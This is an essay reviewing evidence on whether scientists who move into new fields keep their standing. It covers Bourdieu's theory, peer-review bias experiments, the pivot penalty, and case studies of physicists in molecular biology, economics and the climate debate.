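Psychoanalysis is his example of a field that few scientists had reason to enter. Universities resisted it, the training took a long time, and its supporters struggled to show that it worked. Only a strong believer who cared little about reputation would have moved into it. This is hard to reconcile with Bourdieu's use of Freud as someone who regained his status by raising the value of his discipline. Freud fits that description only partly at best, because although he became famous, psychoanalysis never gained much of a place in universities.

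Nobody can observe w, n or p directly, and with suitable values the model fits almost any decision. Braun offers it as a way to form hypotheses rather than as a tested theory. Career data can at least show whether security, talent and connections correlate with changing fields.

### Who changes fields in practice?

In *Off the Beaten Path*, Kelchtermans, Neicu and Veugelers (2022) followed 734 professors of science, engineering and biomedicine at KU Leuven in Belgium from 1992 to 2001. They divided research into 194 fields and counted an entry when a professor published in a field for the first time and later published in it again. Two-thirds of the professors entered a new field at least once, but only 9.2% changed their main field, the one in which they published most. Most entries therefore added to a professor's existing work. In Braun's terms, a scientist gives up little by such a move,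 because she keeps her old reputation and contacts while she builds new ones.

Academic rank had roughly the effect that Frickel and Gross would expect. Among otherwise similar professors, each step up in rank went with a higher chance of entering a new field. Extra years of service lowered that chance, so those who became full professors early were especially likely to branch out. However, the effect of rank lost statistical significance when Kelchtermans and colleagues allowed for events that affect a whole discipline in a particular year, such as a breakthrough. The sample also consists entirely of professors, so it provides little evidence about the weakest scientists, who may move because they can't get a post.

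Kelchtermans and colleagues found that rank made no difference to how far professors moved from their main field. They treated two fields as distant if their journals seldom cited each other, and called a move into a new field a long jump if it was unusually far from the professor's main field. About 13% of moves were long jumps. Professors whose earlier papers had attracted many citations for their discipline were no more likely than others to enter new fields, but those who did were more likely to make long jumps. Prolific professors entered new fields more often but didn't move further.

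The result for highly cited professors fits the idea that people with a lot of scientific capital make the boldest moves. It held when the analysis controlled for each discipline in each year, but not when it controlled for the year alone. The distance measure also ignores direction, so a move from physics to sociology counts the same as the reverse. Kelchtermans and colleagues had no data on the prestige of fields or the professors' family backgrounds, so they could not test whether the highly cited moved to lower-ranked fields or whether social outsiders were more willing to do so.

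The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found stronger evidence that professional security helps scientists change topics. They compared winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, with similarly brilliant contenders. The winners' output fell after the award because they began to study unfamiliar topics. Since the contenders were nearly as good, the medal itself probably gave the winners the freedom to explore.

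Borjas and Doran also found evidence that competition drives people out of a specialty. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians moved away from the specialties that received large numbers of Soviet émigrés. This fits the idea that scientists leave when their prospects get worse, as they do in the account where weaker scientists are the ones who move. Neither result concerns the rank of disciplines, since everyone involved could stay within mathematics.

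*Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) provides less support for the idea that elite scientists are more adventurous. The study covers 2,195 high-energy physicists, mostly theorists. Their opportunities were changing because the Large Hadron Collider, the field's biggest particle accelerator, had found nothing beyond what the standard theory predicted, while astrophysics offered new kinds of data. Gautheron sorted the vocabulary of the physicists' abstracts into 16 research areas and compared each person's work in 2000–2009 and 2015–2019. The change score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of attention a physicist gave each area in the two periods. It runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for a complete change, and half the physicists scored between 0.21 and 0.40.

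Physicists changed topics less if they were senior or had many close collaborators, which Gautheron calls power. They changed more if they had expertise in several areas or if their collaborators had varied expertise. A long-lasting affiliation, a rough sign of job security, made no discernible difference after Gautheron allowed for academic age, although the affiliation data were noisy. Together with each physicist's original research area, these factors explained only 15% of the variation. The sample also leaves out everyone who abandoned high-energy physics, so it can't show who changes discipline.

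Scientists with large networks of co-authors entered more fields at Leuven, but among the physicists they changed their research less. The results may differ because the two studies counted different things. At Leuven two papers were enough for an entry, so the head of a big laboratory could enter a field through her collaborators' work without changing what she mostly did. Gautheron also found that well-connected physicists entered fewer new areas, but counted an entry only when a physicist's attention to an area rose from below average to above average. Well-connected scientists may therefore add fields readily but be slow to commit to them.

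The effort of learning a new area had a clearer influence than any of these personal traits. Gautheron estimated how much effort each shift between areas must have taken if the physicists as a group were moving efficiently. The estimates correlated strongly (0.72) with the share of experts in the old area who lacked expertise in the new one. Many neutrino physicists, for example, moved into dark matter research, where they could reuse much of what they knew. Collider physicists, who had years of data still to come, had change scores 24% lower than the rest.

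Scientists might also move down the ranking because some lower-ranked fields are easier for them to learn, even if no one cared about rank. A theoretical physicist already knows much of the mathematics that economists use, while most economists would need years to catch up in theoretical physics. If more physicists then moved into economics than the reverse, the pattern would fit the status-gradient thesis even if both groups thought equally well of each other. Gautheron's measure of missing expertise allows for this asymmetry, because the share of experts in one area who know another can differ from the share in the opposite direction. A similar measure across whole disciplines could help separate scientists who enter fields that are easy for them from those who enter fields their colleagues look down on.

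## How does standing in one field become authority in another?

A physicist who enters sociology can benefit from her old reputation in three ways. People who cannot easily assess her work may treat her reputation as a sign that the work is good. She may persuade sociologists to value the kind of work she already does well. Or she may win over people outside the field, such as ministers, donors and newspaper readers, and use their support to gain influence inside it. All three can happen in one career, but only the first has had much experimental study.

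### Judging work by its author

The best evidence that a name changes experts' judgments comes from finance. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a real paper by two of their own team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, both at Chapman University. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career research associate with 42. The editor of a finance journal invited some 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name at all.

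The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations didn't name the author. These reviewers could learn the name only from the manuscript, so it couldn't have affected who agreed to review.

| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

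Smith's name helped the paper and Inoua's hurt it. The reviewers' recommendations matter because the journal had recently published 93% of the papers it sent back for revision after the first round of review.

Huber and colleagues think that reviewers assumed a paper by Smith would be good and read it accordingly, which psychologists call a halo effect. Flattery is an unlikely explanation, because the reviewers were anonymous and couldn't win Smith's favour, and few of them can have known him personally. Reviewers who saw his name also thought the figures and tables more appropriate and the conclusions better supported by the data, although every reviewer read the same paper. Reviewers with many citations of their own were just as susceptible.

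A famous name also attracted reviewers. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review, compared with 30.7% for an anonymous invitation. Naming Inoua made no clear difference to how many agreed, but it did affect who agreed. Reviewers who accepted knowing that the paper was his judged it more mildly than those who found out later, which offset some of the harm his name did.

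These results support Bourdieu's claim that knowing an author's rank contaminates judgments of the work. They come from one paper and an extreme contrast in fame, so an ordinary professor's name probably has a smaller effect. They also concern prominence in general rather than whether prominence in one field carries weight in another. The reviewers had all published recently in finance journals, and Smith was a celebrated economist, so his reputation came from their own field or the one closest to it. A famous chemist's name might have impressed them less.

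Letting reviewers see names may even work against people who move between fields. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers* covers 21,535 papers from 71 leading computer science conferences. It finds that newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see names than at those where they could not. The analysis allowed for each conference's size, age and reputation, but the conferences chose their own review systems and may have differed in other ways. If the names were responsible, reviewers were probably favouring people with a record at that conference.

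### Borrowing another field's methods

A newcomer also brings her old field's methods and vocabulary, which may impress readers who have never heard of her. Kimmo Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career, suspected that his new colleagues were too much in awe of equations. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he tested this on 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, recruited through an online labour market. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers. One of the two, chosen at random, included a sentence Eriksson had added. It contained an equation that came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

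The participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The equation raised the rating by 4.7 points on average, but the effect depended on what they had studied.

| Area of degree | Participants | Effect of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

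Only the last two effects were statistically significant. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson thinks people without mathematical training give equations the benefit of the doubt because they can't evaluate them. But he didn't test participants' mathematical skills, so some other difference between the groups could be responsible. Participants also received only 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and most had a master's degree rather than a doctorate, so sociologists reviewing a paper for a journal would presumably read it more carefully.

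If Eriksson is right, a mathematician who moves into sociology gets some extra credit from readers who can't follow her equations, an advantage that a sociologist moving into mathematics doesn't have. But the participants saw no author names, so a sociologist without a mathematics degree could get the same credit by adding an equation.

People may also prefer explanations that mention a more fundamental science. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, a 2016 conference paper by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, ordered six sciences from physics through chemistry, biology, neuroscience and psychology to social science. They based the order on which fields cited each other, and partly on intuition, according to Ammerman's university news report on the work, *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*. The 259 participants, who were online workers and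 psychology students, each rated 12 explanations on a scale from −3 to +3.

Half the participants read explanations that stayed within one science. The others read versions that added irrelevant information from the next science down. One question, for example, was why male anole lizards bob their heads more when other males are nearby. A good explanation was that they are defending territory. The altered version added that aggression goes with high levels of testosterone, but experts had judged that this addition explained nothing further.

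Explanations with the irrelevant information averaged 1.26, and those without it averaged 1.04. This difference of 0.22 was small compared with the 1.23 difference between good and bad explanations. The effect was clearest when neuroscience supplemented psychology and only marginally significant in the four sciences below psychology. In social science, adding psychology lowered the average from 1.13 to 0.90.

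The participants also rated each science for rigour, difficulty and prestige. Their ratings followed the order of the six sciences, except that they put neuroscience above even physics. Prestige might therefore explain why neuroscience was appealing, but it can't explain the reversal in social science, because participants rated psychology above the social sciences too. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike explanations in terms of individual behaviour.

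Later attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce the general preference in three preregistered experiments, some with identical materials. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one failed replication by a student project in its catalogue entry for *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, the journal version of the work by Hopkins and colleagues. That failure is weaker evidence, because the project also found no clear preference for good explanations over bad ones.

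The narrower claim about neuroscience has held up better. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. In the paper's own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among participants with less expertise. In its classroom experiment, however, run over multiple years, 887 German science students each rated one explanation of a psychological finding from −2 to 2, and adding neuroscience to the good explanation lowered its average rating from 0.83 to 0.28.

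Material from some prestigious fields therefore probably impresses people slightly when they can't assess it, but people probably don't generally defer to whichever science is more fundamental. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) asked 82 people which methods would help answer various scientific questions. They generally chose methods from the question's own field or the next more fundamental field. If laypeople thought physics was the authority on everything, they would have chosen its methods much more widely.

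None of these studies tested how people judge work by a named scientist who had changed fields. Huber and colleagues varied the author's fame but kept to one field, while Eriksson's study and the one by Hopkins and colleagues used material from other fields but showed no names. A direct test would send sociologists the same sociology paper under the name of a famous physicist, an equally famous sociologist or an unknown sociologist. Comparing the physicist's results with the other two would give a rough estimate of how much a reputation in physics counts in sociology.

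### Changing what counts as good work

Suppose the physicist's strength is mathematical modelling, while the sociologists she has joined mostly admire fieldwork. She can learn fieldwork or try to convince them that good sociology consists of mathematical models. If she convinces them, her training becomes valuable in sociology, as does the training of any physicist who follows her.

In his 1991 essay, Bourdieu described this kind of contest in the language of markets. He wrote that researchers want the best return on their work at current prices, but also promote the "mode of price setting" that favours their own skills and equipment. In one of his examples, the head of a large research organisation with staff, money and advanced equipment has an interest in defining proper social science as large random surveys with statistical analysis, because smaller rivals can't afford them.

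Another example is the dispute over who made a discovery. One scientist notices something that existing theory doesn't cover, and another later develops a theory that explains it. Both can claim the discovery, and who gets the credit depends on whether the field values observation or theory more. Bourdieu thought such disputes were so bitter because they also settle how much each side's skills are worth.

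However, he was writing about researchers who already have a lot of capital in a field. He expected newcomers to do most of the adapting. He wrote that entering a field requires something like a religious conversion, in which people set aside their ordinary ways of thinking and accept the field's rules and aims. A physicist who wants sociologists to change their standards therefore needs some power over them first, for instance as a journal editor or head of department. Her reputation may help her get such a post. She would also find it easier to change standards in a subject with few established researchers, as Fechner did when he began measuring sensations.

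Eriksson's paper is a small example of a newcomer applying his old field's standards. He complained that social scientists used equations where simple logic would do, and he pointed out that reviewers in pure mathematics don't tolerate sentences with no clear meaning. If social scientists accepted this complaint, people with good mathematical training, including Eriksson, would gain standing among them. The standard he proposed could still be an improvement.

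Hiding authors' names from reviewers would help to show whether sociologists admire a physicist's papers only because she is famous or because they have come to prefer mathematical models. If only her fame matters, she loses her advantage when her papers are anonymous. If sociologists have come to prefer models, her anonymous papers still do well, and so do those of sociologists who have learned to build models.

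It is hard to tell whether a field changed its standards because a newcomer had influence or because her methods were better. Bourdieu held that no neutral judge can decide whose definition of science is right. Still, a historian can ask whether the new methods solved problems the field cared about before she arrived. If they did, she earned strictly scientific authority in the ordinary way. The case that her influence changed the standards is stronger if she mainly persuaded the field to stop asking its old questions.

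### Winning support from outside

A newcomer who can't persuade a field's specialists may find a more receptive audience outside the field. Bourdieu thought appealing to outsiders was most tempting in the social sciences, because powerful people want advice on how to govern and arguments that justify their position. The general public may also be receptive, since laypeople often can't tell whose expertise is relevant, as in the fluoridation dispute.

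Most participants in the experiments with irrelevant neuroscience were laypeople, so the results are more relevant to public judgment than to expert review. They give only modest support to the idea that the public is easy to impress, because the effects were small and participants could usually tell good explanations from bad ones. But newspaper readers have less information than these participants did, because an article may report only the scientist's title and conclusion.

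Public support gives a scientist from another field authority among specialists only if it affects something they care about, most obviously money and posts. If a donor pays for an institute, for example, she can hire researchers and train students, and her rivals then have to respond to the group's papers. A government committee might likewise give her a say over which projects receive grants. Public support helps more in fields with little autonomy, where outsiders control more of what researchers need. In other fields she may remain famous with the public without gaining authority among specialists, as some physicists have in the climate debate.

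Fame can also count against a scientist. In 1992 the US National Academy of Sciences declined to elect the astronomer Carl Sagan, and many people blamed his colleagues' resentment of his success on television. A newcomer to a field who seems to appeal to the public rather than to the specialists might well meet more hostility than Sagan, who was working in his own field.

The experiments don't test whether public fame in turn increases a scientist's authority within the field. Testing this would require following scientists over time to see whether public attention rose before or after they received new grants and posts. Even then, good work could have caused both.

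### Should people defer to eminent outsiders?

Deferring to famous newcomers can look like a mistake, and the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne made a version of that case in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). He defines an epistemic trespasser as an expert in one field who passes judgment on questions in another where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and colds. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't have the benefits Pauling described.

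Ballantyne argues that experts who trespass on other fields may lack relevant evidence, or the skill to interpret it, and are badly placed to notice what they lack. Being right so often in their own field can make them overconfident in others. But many important questions need evidence from several fields, so almost anyone who works on them will trespass at some point. He recommends that experts be more modest and more willing to rely on people with the missing expertise, not that they keep to their own subjects.

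Deference can be defended because success is evidence of ability. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* attributes to Merton the view that judgments of eminent scientists' past work are already evidence of the quality of their new work. In *The system of peer review tends to favour established names and institutions*, a newspaper column about the experiment with Smith and Inoua, Ahuja (2022) notes that one might defend status bias as a reasonable short cut, because prizes are one benchmark of quality. A busy reader can't check everything, and choosing papers by their authors' records is better than choosing at random.

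Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a reputation should count:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

When a star scientist backs an idea, the likelihood ratio for that evidence is her chance of backing a good idea divided by her chance of backing a bad one. Suppose that 10% of new ideas are good, so the odds are 1 to 9. In her own field she backs 60% of the good ideas she meets and 20% of the bad ones, a ratio of 3. Her support raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. In a distant field she backs 60% of the good ideas but 50% of the bad ones, a ratio of 1.2. Her support then raises the odds only to 1.2 to 9, a probability of about 12%.

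The same invented figures are easier to follow as counts of 100 ideas:

| | All ideas | Backed in her own field | Backed in a distant field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Bad ideas | 90 | 18 | 45 |
| Share that are good | 10% | 25% | 12% |

Even in her own field, three-quarters of the ideas she backs are bad, so her support there is a good reason to read a paper but not enough to believe it. In the distant field, her support is barely a reason to read one paper before another.

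On this view, Ballantyne's argument is compatible with the case for deference. Eminence usually counts for something, but often for much less outside the field where someone earned it. The two sides can still disagree about how quickly its value falls with distance from that field, and the answer probably depends on the claim. A mathematician who says that an epidemiologist has made an algebraic mistake is using skills that carry over completely. If she says that patients are misreporting their symptoms, her mathematics gives her little advantage over anyone else.

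The ratio can also fall below 1. A star might be drawn to bad ideas in a field she doesn't know because they resemble ideas that worked in her old one. If 10% of ideas are good, and she backs half of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, an idea she backs has only about an 8% chance of being good.

A specialist's opinion will often outweigh that of the star from the distant field. Suppose a specialist is three times as likely to reject a bad idea as a good one, so that a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. If the star backs an idea and the specialist independently rejects it, the combined ratio is 1.2 × 1/3 = 0.4, and the chance that the idea is good drops to about 4%.

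If two scientists, each with a ratio of 3, independently reach the same favourable view, the chance rises from 10% to 50%. If the second is only following the first, it rises to just 25%, as it would on the first scientist's view alone. A star newcomer may attract many followers who haven't checked her idea, and an observer who counts each of them as independent evidence will become far too confident.

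Peer review has a similar problem. In the finance experiment, showing reviewers Smith's name instead of no name roughly tripled the odds that they would recommend something other than rejection. This may be rational, since a laureate had co-written the paper. But an editor normally knows who the authors are and asks for reviews to learn something more. If reviewers have already raised their ratings because of the name, an editor who also allows for it counts the same reputation twice.

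To estimate the ratio for eminent newcomers, someone would have to record which ideas in the new field they supported and which they didn't, and later check which held up. A list of famous successes isn't enough, because the ratio depends just as much on how often the same people backed ideas that failed.

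## Do scientists keep their standing when they change fields?

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues analysed more than 25 million scientific papers and over a million US patents. They found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work tended to have, and they called this loss the pivot penalty. A record of how eminent newcomers' ideas fared would show directly whether scientists keep their standing when they change fields, and this study is the closest substitute.

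### The average move

They measured a move by the journals a scientist cites. They counted how often her earlier papers had cited each journal, did the same for her new paper, and compared the two lists:

pivot = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

The similarity is 1 if both lists cite the same journals in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no journal in common. Suppose her earlier papers cited a physics journal 30 times and a chemistry journal 40 times, while her new paper cites the chemistry journal 30 times and a biology journal 40 times. Only the chemistry journal is on both lists, so the top of the fraction is 40 × 30 = 1,200. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. Each length is √(30² + 40²) = 50, so the product is 2,500. The similarity is 1,200/2,500 = 0.48, and the pivot is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

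Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest.

To check whether the penalty arose because weaker scientists change fields more often, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, and the penalty remained. They also looked at events that pushed or pulled people into new work. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, scientists from many fields started to study it. Their COVID papers attracted many citations, but the scientists who had moved furthest from their earlier work benefited less.

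The penalty affected junior and senior researchers, and prolific and less prolific ones. Seniority and output are only rough signs of reputation, but if standing carried over in full, senior and prolific researchers should have escaped the penalty. They may still have done better than unknown newcomers. A star whose chance of a hit falls by more than two-thirds, from 30% to 9%, is still ahead of an average scientist who never moved.

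Citations can't show whether the new work was worse or readers in the new field didn't know the author. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) helps a little, because it covers applicants to doctoral programmes, who have hardly any reputation to lose. Those who applied outside their own discipline were already at a disadvantage, so lost reputation can't fully explain the penalty for changing fields. Admissions committees may have doubted that these applicants had the right training or would fit in.

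A recommendation from someone who had published in the target discipline removed roughly three-quarters of the disadvantage. Committees may have trusted a familiar name, which would make this a minor example of an applicant benefiting from a recommender's standing. But applicants who have worked with such a person have probably also learned more about the field, which could also explain the result. The finding is only suggestive.

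The applicants from other fields who got in were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. If committees had held them to an unfairly high standard, the few who were admitted should have done better than their classmates. Their results suggest the committees' doubts were at least partly justified, although a department reluctant to admit outsiders may also support them less afterwards.

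Neither study examined rank, and the measures used by Hill and colleagues and in the Leuven study do not distinguish the direction of a move. The status-gradient thesis implies that a physicist who moves into sociology should face a smaller penalty than a sociologist who moves equally far into physics. Researchers could test this by sorting the moves by direction.

### Physicists in molecular biology

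Molecular biology is the standard example of another science in which physicists did well. It began partly with an invitation in 1936, when the geneticist Hermann Muller, who had shown that X-rays cause mutations, said that physicists and chemists had to help explain the gene and asked for volunteers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*, several famous physicists turned to heredity over the next decade.

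Max Delbrück was a young theoretical physicist, not yet famous, when a lecture by his teacher Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, interested him in biology. Bohr suggested that physical and biological descriptions of life might complement each other, as the wave and particle descriptions of light do. Delbrück hoped that studying genes would reveal a similar paradox. It never did, and he succeeded for other reasons.

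Delbrück chose to study phages, viruses that infect bacteria, because they are simple and multiply within half an hour. A few bacteria in a culture usually survive a phage attack, and their descendants are resistant. Bacteriologists disagreed about whether contact with the virus made those cells resistant or whether they had mutated beforehand. In 1943 Delbrück and Salvador Luria, a microbiologist with a medical degree, found a way to test which explanation was right.

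Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures separately, exposed each to the virus and counted the survivors. If contact with the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, so the counts should differ only by chance, with a variance about equal to their mean. If the mutations happen before contact, a cell that mutates ten generations before the virus arrives leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that mutates just before leaves only itself. Most cultures should then have few survivors, and an occasional one should have a huge number. They found this second pattern, with a variance far above the mean.

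Luria had the idea for the experiment and Delbrück worked out most of the mathematics. They published the work in *Genetics*, where the people best able to find a mistake would read it. A geneticist who had never heard of Delbrück could repeat the experiment, so the authority he gained from it was strictly scientific.

Leo Szilard came to biology with a much bigger name. He had conceived the nuclear chain reaction and helped to start the American atomic bomb project. He entered the field as a student in 1947, when he took the summer course on phages that Delbrück had set up at Cold Spring Harbor, in New York State. With the chemist Aaron Novick he then built the chemostat, a vessel that keeps bacteria growing at a steady rate by adding nutrients and draining the overflow. They used it to measure how fast mutations build up, and microbiologists still use it. In his Nobel lecture, the French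 biologist Jacques Monod credited Szilard with proposing that a substance can switch on a gene by blocking whatever keeps it off.

Francis Crick had almost no scientific standing to carry from physics into biology. He had a physics degree and had spent the war designing naval mines, and he had no doctorate when he and James Watson published the structure of DNA in 1953. But he had helped work out how a helix scatters X-rays, which made him quick to see what the X-ray evidence from DNA implied.

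Szilard, Delbrück and Crick all moved from physics to biology. Szilard had the greatest reputation when he changed fields and Crick the least, yet Crick and Delbrück won Nobel Prizes for their biology and Szilard did not. This is evidence against the idea that biologists rewarded these scientists mainly for their fame in physics, though three careers are too few to establish a rule.

George Gamow's reputation as a physicist probably helped his idea about the genetic code get a hearing among biologists, but it did not protect the idea from being disproved. Gamow, known for his work on the Big Bang, suggested in 1954 that DNA specifies proteins through overlapping groups of three bases. Crick and others then began to work on the problem. But overlapping groups share bases, which limits which amino acids can sit next to each other in a protein. By 1957 Sydney Brenner had shown that amino acids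 in the known proteins had too many different neighbours for such a code, which would have needed more than the 64 triplets that four bases allow (4³).

### Methods or authority?

Historians disagree about how much of physics' contribution to biology was technical. In *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology* (1990), Evelyn Fox Keller described a "cognitive and political synergy". She thought biologists had borrowed the social authority of physics as well as its skills, and had used that authority to change what people expected of biology. This resembles the contests over standards that Bourdieu described, except that many of the people using the prestige of physics were biologists.

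There is good evidence that authority mattered. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger published *What Is Life?*, a short book on how quantum physics might explain the stability of genes. It contained little new biology, and its suggestion that living things might reveal new laws of physics came to nothing. But Watson, Crick and Maurice Wilkins, who shared a Nobel Prize for their work on DNA, all said it influenced them. An unknown author with the same ideas would have been very unlikely to reach that audience. Money also came from outside biology. The Rockefeller Foundation funded much of the early work through Warren Weaver, a mathematician who gave molecular biology its name.

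Biochemists, who already studied the chemistry of life, were less impressed. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called molecular biology the practice of biochemistry without a licence. Abir-Am, in *The politics of macromolecules*, treats the quarrel as a dispute about authority as well as molecules. Biochemists defended the methods of an established discipline, while molecular biologists claimed the right to cross between disciplines. In her account, they were partly disputing whether authority in a scientific revolution comes from nature or from society.

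Olby (1990) notes in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* that biology already had a biophysical tradition before molecular biology emerged in the 1930s. The new programme differed in aiming to explain biological function by structure, down to the molecules. It could not have done this without physicists' X-ray methods, whatever prestige the physicists had.

The two accounts are compatible if the physicists' authority and their methods had different effects. The reputation of physics helped to attract money, recruits and attention. The results lasted because other laboratories could check them, and biologists dropped those that failed, such as Gamow's code. It is harder to say whether biologists with the same money and attention would have reached the same results without the physicists.

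Conditions also favoured the newcomers. Nautilus' *Why Physics Is Not a Discipline* describes the boundary between physics and biology as easier to cross in the mid-20th century than it is today. Phage genetics had few established researchers, which made it much easier for a newcomer to influence than a field like chemistry. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded most phage researchers to work on the same seven viruses, which made their results comparable.

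### Physicists in economics

Econophysicists study markets using the mathematics of systems with many interacting parts, such as gases and magnets. They have published a large literature, and many have built careers on this work, but economists have mostly ignored them.

One of their main subjects is how often extreme price changes occur. If daily changes followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, a move of five standard deviations would happen about once in 7,000 years of trading. Stock markets have had many such days in the past century. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot pointed out the problem in 1963, using cotton prices, and proposed a family of distributions with much fatter tails. He published in the *Journal of Business*, which financial economists read. Eugene Fama, later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote about the idea in the same journal that year and developed it in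 1965.

Economists later lost interest, partly because the standard theory of investment uses variance to measure risk, and variance is infinite in Mandelbrot's distributions. Physicists revived the subject in the 1990s. An early example, Rosario Mantegna's 1991 paper on the Milan stock exchange, appeared in *Physica A*, a journal of statistical physics.

Gingras and Schinckus (2012), in *The Institutionalization of Econophysics in the Shadow of Physics*, used publication data to identify the core authors in econophysics and the disciplines closest to it. The physicists wrote about markets but published largely in physics journals, where referees could judge the mathematics but few would know whether an economist had already solved the problem. Universities also taught the subject in physics departments, including at Warsaw and Wrocław. A young econophysicist could therefore earn a doctorate,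 publish and get a job without having to convince an economist.

Econophysicists kept their standing because they changed their subject matter but stayed within physics. In Bourdieu's terms, they remained in the same field because they still competed for the good opinion of physicists.

People who trade in markets were more welcoming to econophysicists than many economists, who saw them as dilettantes. The physicist Imre Kondor, who had co-organised a 1997 econophysics conference in Budapest, went to work in a bank soon afterwards. He told the journal *Science* that he never met any animosity at the bank, in remarks that Physics Today excerpted in *The controversial subject of econophysics* (2009). A bank can profit from a better estimate of risk whether or not it fits economic theory, and it can check the estimate against its own losses.

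Economists may have rejected the econophysicists because they were outsiders. Fourcade and colleagues found that economists rarely cite other disciplines. But some economists sympathetic to econophysics had specific complaints about the work. In 2006 Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod published *Worrying Trends in Econophysics* in *Physica A* so that physicists would see it. They credited econophysicists with important findings about finance, but objected that many didn't know the economic literature, used weak statistics and expected to find universal laws where there might be none.

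Their most serious objection was of a kind that a physicist's reputation doesn't help to answer. It concerned models of income that treat money like energy in a gas. Colliding molecules exchange energy while the total stays the same, and in these models people who meet exchange money in the same way. An industrial economy produces new income, so a model that holds the total fixed leaves out the main thing economists want to explain.

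Jovanovic and Schinckus (2016), in *Breaking down the barriers between econophysics and financial economics*, attribute the lack of recognition mainly to a difference in scientific culture. In his Cambridge thesis, Schinckus traces the controversy to econophysicists' use of analogies with physical systems, which differs from how financial economists build models. On this view, each side may have been applying its own standards in good faith.

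The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who also helps run a hedge fund, gave the econophysicists' reply in a 2019 essay quoted in *J. P. Bouchaud: Econophysics – still fringe after 30 years?* He complained that mainstream economists had built their policy tools on the assumption that people are rational calculators with infinite foresight. In 2003 the Nobel laureate Robert Lucas declared that economists had solved the central problem of preventing depressions, and the financial crisis came five years later. If Bouchaud is right, economists' refusal to listen is a poor guide to the quality of the physicists' work. But the economists' failure doesn't show that the physicists' models would have done better, and Bouchaud concedes in his title that econophysics is still fringe.

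A few econophysicists did reach an audience of economists. The physicist Eugene Stanley and two colleagues worked with the economist Xavier Gabaix on a theory that large investors' trades cause extreme price movements. They published it in 2006 in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal. Gabaix knew what the journal's referees would ask, much as Luria knew which questions interested bacteriologists.

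### Physicists in the climate debate

Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz were far more eminent than the physicists who founded molecular biology had been when they changed fields. Jastrow was an astrophysicist, Nierenberg had worked on the atomic bomb, and Seitz was a leading solid-state physicist and a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. All three rose to influence as government advisers during the Cold War, as Oreskes (2015) describes in *From nuclear winter to climate change*, a paper drawn from *Merchants of Doubt*, her book with Erik Conway.

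In 1984 they founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank, to defend President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Most American scientists and engineers opposed the plan. The three men argued that experts were still divided, and that the media therefore owed the dissenters equal time. At the end of the 1980s they began making the same argument about global warming.

The scientists described in *Merchants of Doubt* kept their standing with journalists and politicians. Hulme, in *My 2010 'Climate Book of the Year'*, quotes Oreskes and Conway's summary that "the press quoted these men as experts, and politicians listened to them". Yet according to NYU's review of *Merchants of Doubt*, the network around them attacked other people's findings and never contributed original research to support its case. Climate scientists therefore had no research from them to recognise.

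They weren't complete outsiders, however. Nierenberg had directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, where Charles Keeling measured the rise in carbon dioxide, and had chaired a National Academy report on climate in 1983. Jastrow had founded the NASA institute in New York that later became a centre of climate modelling. Laypeople could easily mistake their authority in institutions close to climate science for expertise in the subject.

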